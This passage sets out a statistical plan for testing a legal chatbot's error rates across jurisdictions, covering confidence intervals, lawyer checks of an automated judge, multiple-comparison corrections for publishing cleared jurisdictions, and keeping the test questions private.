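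Results for some jurisdictions will remain inconclusive. If a jurisdiction has 8 wrong answers out of 60, the confidence interval for its error rate is about 7% to 24%, and with 16 wrong out of 120 it is still 8% to 21%. The company should treat such a jurisdiction as not yet cleared, and either pay for more questions or launch there later.

Lawyers mark 50 answers from each jurisdiction, half with search on and half with it off. That gives 500 marked answers per group, enough to estimate the judge's errors separately for each group. If the judge marks many wrong answers as correct in the least documented group, the company should use money from round two to have lawyers mark more of that group's answers.

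If the company publishes a list of cleared jurisdictions, it also has to account for the fact that testing 50 jurisdictions gives it 50 chances to clear one wrongly. To keep the chance of any wrong entries below about 5%, it could clear a jurisdiction after round one only if at most one of the 60 answers was wrong, rather than at most three. Few jurisdictions would pass. If the company finds this too strict, it can use the looser rule and state that a few of the cleared jurisdictions may have error rates above the limit.

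The company should keep the questions private, because a later model could learn the answers if they appeared in its training text. It can then rerun the whole test on each new version of the chatbot for about $5,000, plus lawyers' fees for updating the answer keys where the law has changed and rechecking the judge.
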